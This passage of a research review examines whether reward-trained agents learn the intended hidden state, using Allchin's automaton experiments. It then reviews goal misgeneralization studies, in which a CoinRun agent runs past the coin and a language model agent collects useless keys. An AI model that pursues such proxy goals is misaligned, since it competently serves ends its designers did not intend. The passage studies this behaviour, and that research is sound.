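At each step of an episode, the agent chooses the next symbol with probability 1/2; otherwise the program picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether it is its turn, and how many steps remain, but never the machine's state. It earns a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state ("even" for parity) and 0 if not.

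An agent could always determine the state by keeping count. Under random play, the current symbol gives no information about parity after the first step, so a network that tracked parity perfectly would have an R of 1 bit.

Let V(q, r) be the probability that a perfect agent succeeds from state q with r steps left. At the end of the episode, V(q, 0) is 1 for an accepting state and 0 for any other. Before that,

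V(q, r) = 0.5 × (value after the best symbol) + 0.5 × (average value after a random symbol)

where the values on the right are those with r − 1 steps left. Allchin calculates V from the end of the episode backwards, a method called backward induction.

For parity with one step left, an agent that gets the last turn can always make the count even, while a random symbol does so half the time. V is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 from either state. With two steps left, every symbol leads to a state where V is 0.75, so V is again 0.75, and the same holds for any length. Allchin divides each agent's success rate by V, the best possible rate, to get a relative score. Random play succeeds half the time, so its relative score is 0.5/0.75 = 0.67.

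The calculation also shows that a perfect agent needs the count only if it gets the last turn, when it has to know the parity of everything that came before. Until then, both symbols are equally good.

### What reward training produced

Allchin mainly used a GRU, a standard recurrent network with gates that control what information it keeps. When he trained one directly to identify the state, it was right every time, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. So if a GRU trained by reward did not learn the state, lack of capacity was not the reason.

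Allchin trained agents by reward, then used a linear probe to read the state from their activity. The probe gap is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. The table compares A2C, a basic reinforcement learning method, with PPO, a stronger one. Each method either gave every action full credit for the final reward or gave earlier actions less credit. In the second task, the symbols are the digits of a binary number, and the agent succeeds if the number is divisible by 3.

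| Training | Credit for early actions | Parity: relative score | Parity: probe gap | Divisible by 3: relative score | Divisible by 3: probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | – | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C | Full | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C | Reduced | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO | Full | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO | Reduced | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

On parity, A2C learned nothing useful, and PPO learned part of the state, with large differences between runs. Five times as much A2C training left parity at the level of random play, but raised the score on divisibility by 3 from 0.51 to 0.95 and the probe gap to 0.34. So on some tasks, an agent that fails to learn the state may just need more training.

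With PPO, the relative score fell as the counters got larger, from 0.94 for divisibility by 3 to 0.46 for divisibility by 11. For divisibility by 11, the probe gap was only 31% of the gap Allchin obtained by also training the network to predict the true state.

### Automata that never forget

Parity is difficult even though it has only two states. A machine that records only the last digit also has two states, but is much easier:

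| Machine | Current state | State after a 0 | State after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Even | Even | Odd |
| Parity | Odd | Odd | Even |
| Last digit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Last digit | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the parity machine, no symbol takes two different states to the same state. Such a machine is called a permutation automaton because each symbol only rearranges the states. In the last-digit machine, a 0 leads to the same state from every state, so earlier symbols no longer matter. An agent that misreads one symbol in the parity task has the wrong parity from then on, while in the last-digit task the next symbol corrects the mistake.

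Allchin generated 153 random automata with three to seven states and trained five networks on each with PPO. He measured how much of the possible improvement over guessing the probe achieved:

recovery = (probe accuracy − guessing accuracy) / (1 − guessing accuracy)

Allchin counted the state as missing if average recovery was below 0.5, and a score as good if it was at least 0.85. If always guessing the most common state is right 40% of the time, a probe needs 70% accuracy to reach a recovery of 0.5.

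| Type of automaton | State missing | State recovered, poor score | State recovered, good score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 permutation automata | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| 50 others | 20 | 13 | 17 |

The permutation property is therefore a useful warning that can be checked before training. But it does not fully explain the failures, since 20 of the other 50 automata also failed, and PPO learned divisibility by 3 well even though it is a permutation automaton.

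The failure rate also depends on which automata Allchin chose, and he deliberately included many permutation automata. When he derived automata from the logs of seven real processes, such as loan applications and hospital billing, none were permutation automata and PPO could learn them all. An automaton for checking barcode numbers was a permutation automaton, and a probe for its state stayed at chance accuracy.

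The designer's state might contain distinctions that an agent doesn't need, much as a distal description need not match a proximal one. To check this, Allchin merged states that had the same value and the same best symbols at every point in an episode, and no automaton changed category. The merged states could still include unnecessary detail, since the agent may not need every distinction at every step.

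An agent can also act so that it has less to remember. In the parity task, it could make the count of 1s even on each of its turns, so it would only have to count the 1s since its last turn. A probe tested on the agent's own episodes might succeed because the agent had kept the task simple. When Allchin tested the same networks on random sequences instead, the number of permutation automata with a missing state rose from 86 to 93.

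Allchin suggests that these tasks are hard partly because the final reward contains little information about early choices. Suppose an agent that has not yet learned to respond to later symbols chooses a symbol with ten steps left. A single random symbol after that makes even and odd equally likely, so the agent's choice can affect the result only if all ten remaining turns are its own, which has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Allchin proves a similar limit for other permutation automata in which random symbols mix the states, but does not claim that training must therefore fail.

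This can't be the whole explanation, because early choices have no effect on the last-digit machine either. The agent can safely forget them there, but in the parity task it has to remember early symbols even though the reward gives it almost no incentive to.

### Missing the state or using it badly

Two agents with equally poor scores can have different problems. Allchin calls it a perception gap when the network could represent the state but the probe does not recover it, and a planning gap when the probe recovers the state but the agent still scores poorly. The barcode agent had a perception gap, with a relative score of 0.18 and a probe gap of 0.03. An agent that had to make a sequence end in 1000 had a planning gap, with a score of only 0.41 but a probe gap of 0.62.

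An agent with a planning gap may still use the state. On a similar task, Allchin edited the activity of five networks in a way meant to represent a different state. In three networks, these edits changed the agent's choice as predicted more often than random edits did, in up to 47% of cases. In the other two, they did so no more often than random edits.

Agents rarely scored high without the state. Of the 106 automata whose state was missing, only two had a relative score of at least 0.85, and the median was 0.48. Most of these agents had therefore learned neither the state nor another way to do the task.

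Altogether, agents scored at least 0.85 on 28 automata, and the probe recovered the state in 26 of them. In this sample, a high score was good evidence that the agent had learned the state. But Allchin had excluded automata on which random play came close to the best possible score. A high score is much weaker evidence of learning the state where a simple habit works well, as it did in Seth's low-noise arena.

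### Running past the coin

An agent can also do well in training by following something that merely accompanies its designer's goal. In new surroundings, such an agent may still act competently but pursue a different goal from the one its reward specified, which *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls "goal misgeneralization".

Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. They then made the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, so "move right" described its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

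The agent's network had no recurrent connections and the coin was in plain view, so memory was not the problem. Most of the agents that failed in Allchin's work differ from this one because they also did badly in training. His two agents that scored highly without tracking the intended state are the most similar to it.

Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) showed that collecting a coin is weak evidence of pursuing it. An agent trained with the coin always at the end collected it in 59.1% of the changed levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.5%, so the trained agent probably collected many of those coins only because they were in its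 path.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested how many exceptions an agent needs to see before it learns the intended goal. In one game, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse went to the corner wherever the cheese was, until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the levels. The threshold was also about 10% in a second game, and about 1% in a third. If only 1% of levels are exceptions, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the maximum score, and training may not correct such a small loss.

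They therefore tried choosing the levels on which the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. This usually worked with far fewer exceptions. But in a game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible score badly. This problem doesn't arise with Allchin's automata, because V gives the best score exactly.

An agent's unintended goals can be quite consistent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find a coloured shape in a maze, most of them in two stages with different targets. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. In about 90% of the held-out pairs, one score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second.

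These agents generally relied more on shape than on colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a maze agent that was trained to reach a yellow line and then chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. We therefore can't predict which feature an agent will follow from the reward alone.

### A language model's blurred map

An agent may also pursue the right goal with a wrong map. To test this, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compared the moves of a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, with the best moves on the true grid and the best moves on the map decoded from the model's activity. GPT-OSS-20B is not a recurrent controller, and it received the whole grid as text, so it did not have to remember its surroundings.

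The decoded map was coarse. It tended to mark several squares around the agent and the goal, although the most likely squares were, on average, less than two steps from the true ones. It showed the walls much less accurately.

Averaged over five grid sizes, 86.9% of the model's moves were best on the true grid and 82.5% were best on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many errors came from an inaccurate internal map, not from a lack of goal-directedness. Judging the 57.9% figure also requires knowing how often a wrong move picked at random would be right on the decoded map.

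The result reversed when the researchers allowed several likely positions for the agent and the goal instead of one, with the moves now fitting the decoded maps better than the true grid. They interpret this as planning under uncertainty, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct. Blurring the true positions by the same amount would make the comparison fairer.

The evidence that the model uses this map to choose its moves is weak. The researchers replaced some of the model's activity with its activity on a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Changing a single layer had no effect at the points in the text from which they had decoded the map. The model's moves changed only when the researchers altered all layers at once, and only at the words describing the grid or just before the answer.

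The model also showed something like goal misgeneralization. In grids with a key but no door, it picked up the useless key on 17% of trips. The researchers suspect that it learned during training to associate keys with progress in games.

### What carries over to evolved controllers

A genetic algorithm also works from one total score per life. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2011) explains that it credits individual decisions only indirectly. Allchin's main warning therefore applies to evolved controllers too.

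His explanation in terms of early choices does not directly apply to a genetic algorithm, which compares whole controllers, because it concerns the signal that a gradient method assigns to each action. Suppose one controller tracks parity perfectly and another guesses, and each plays one episode. The tracker outscores the guesser with probability 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, scores lower with probability 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and otherwise ties, so selection would favour a tracker if one ever appeared.

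Getting there by small improvements is harder. If a network misreads each symbol with probability e, its count after n symbols is right with probability

(1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ) / 2

A network that misreads one symbol in ten is right only 50.6% of the time after 20 symbols, hardly better than guessing. Selection would therefore barely favor a controller that was already quite good at counting, which is a version of the bootstrap problem.

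Path integration has a similar structure. On an open plane, a given movement shifts every possible position by the same amount, so different positions never converge and errors accumulate. Vickerstaff and Di Paolo's agents still evolved to integrate paths reliably. Their task was easier to learn gradually because an agent with a small error in its home vector still got close to the nest and received partial credit. This suggests that controllers can evolve to track a state that retains the effect of every past movement if nearly correct tracking earns a nearly full score.

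The homing robot's task was even more forgiving, because the robot could keep getting information about its position from the lamp and walls. Allchin found that even occasional hints can make a large difference. When he added a symbol to the divisible-by-5 task that identified the true state on 10% of steps and was random on the rest, the relative score rose from 0.50 to 0.90 and the probe gap from 0.14 to 0.38.

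Hintze and colleagues suggested that an evolved controller may have a memory that evolution did not create. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) gave agents recurrent networks with fixed random weights and trained only the other parts. These agents matched fully trained ones on most tasks, including some that required recalling information over hundreds of steps. However, Wang and colleagues note that agents with such fixed networks failed on counting tasks in earlier work. Random connections may be enough to preserve some information about the past but not to keep a running count.

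Success at many goals, as in the theorem of Richens and colleagues, would be better evidence of tracking the intended state than success at one. Cifuentes showed that goals with only two alternatives are enough for such a result, but Allchin's agents each had a single task.

It is also unclear whether evolution and gradient training leave the same information in a network. Li and colleagues found the stable loops in networks trained either way, whereas the activity of random networks drifted apart after a small disturbance. But they measured this stability in mazes for evolution strategies and in a video game for gradient training. A stable loop also need not contain the state that the designer meant the network to track.

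Allchin trained all his agents with gradient methods. Evolving recurrent controllers on the same automata, with one total score per life, would show whether they fail on the same ones as his agents. Also probing the random networks of the first generation would show how much of any state recovered from the evolved controllers was there from the start.
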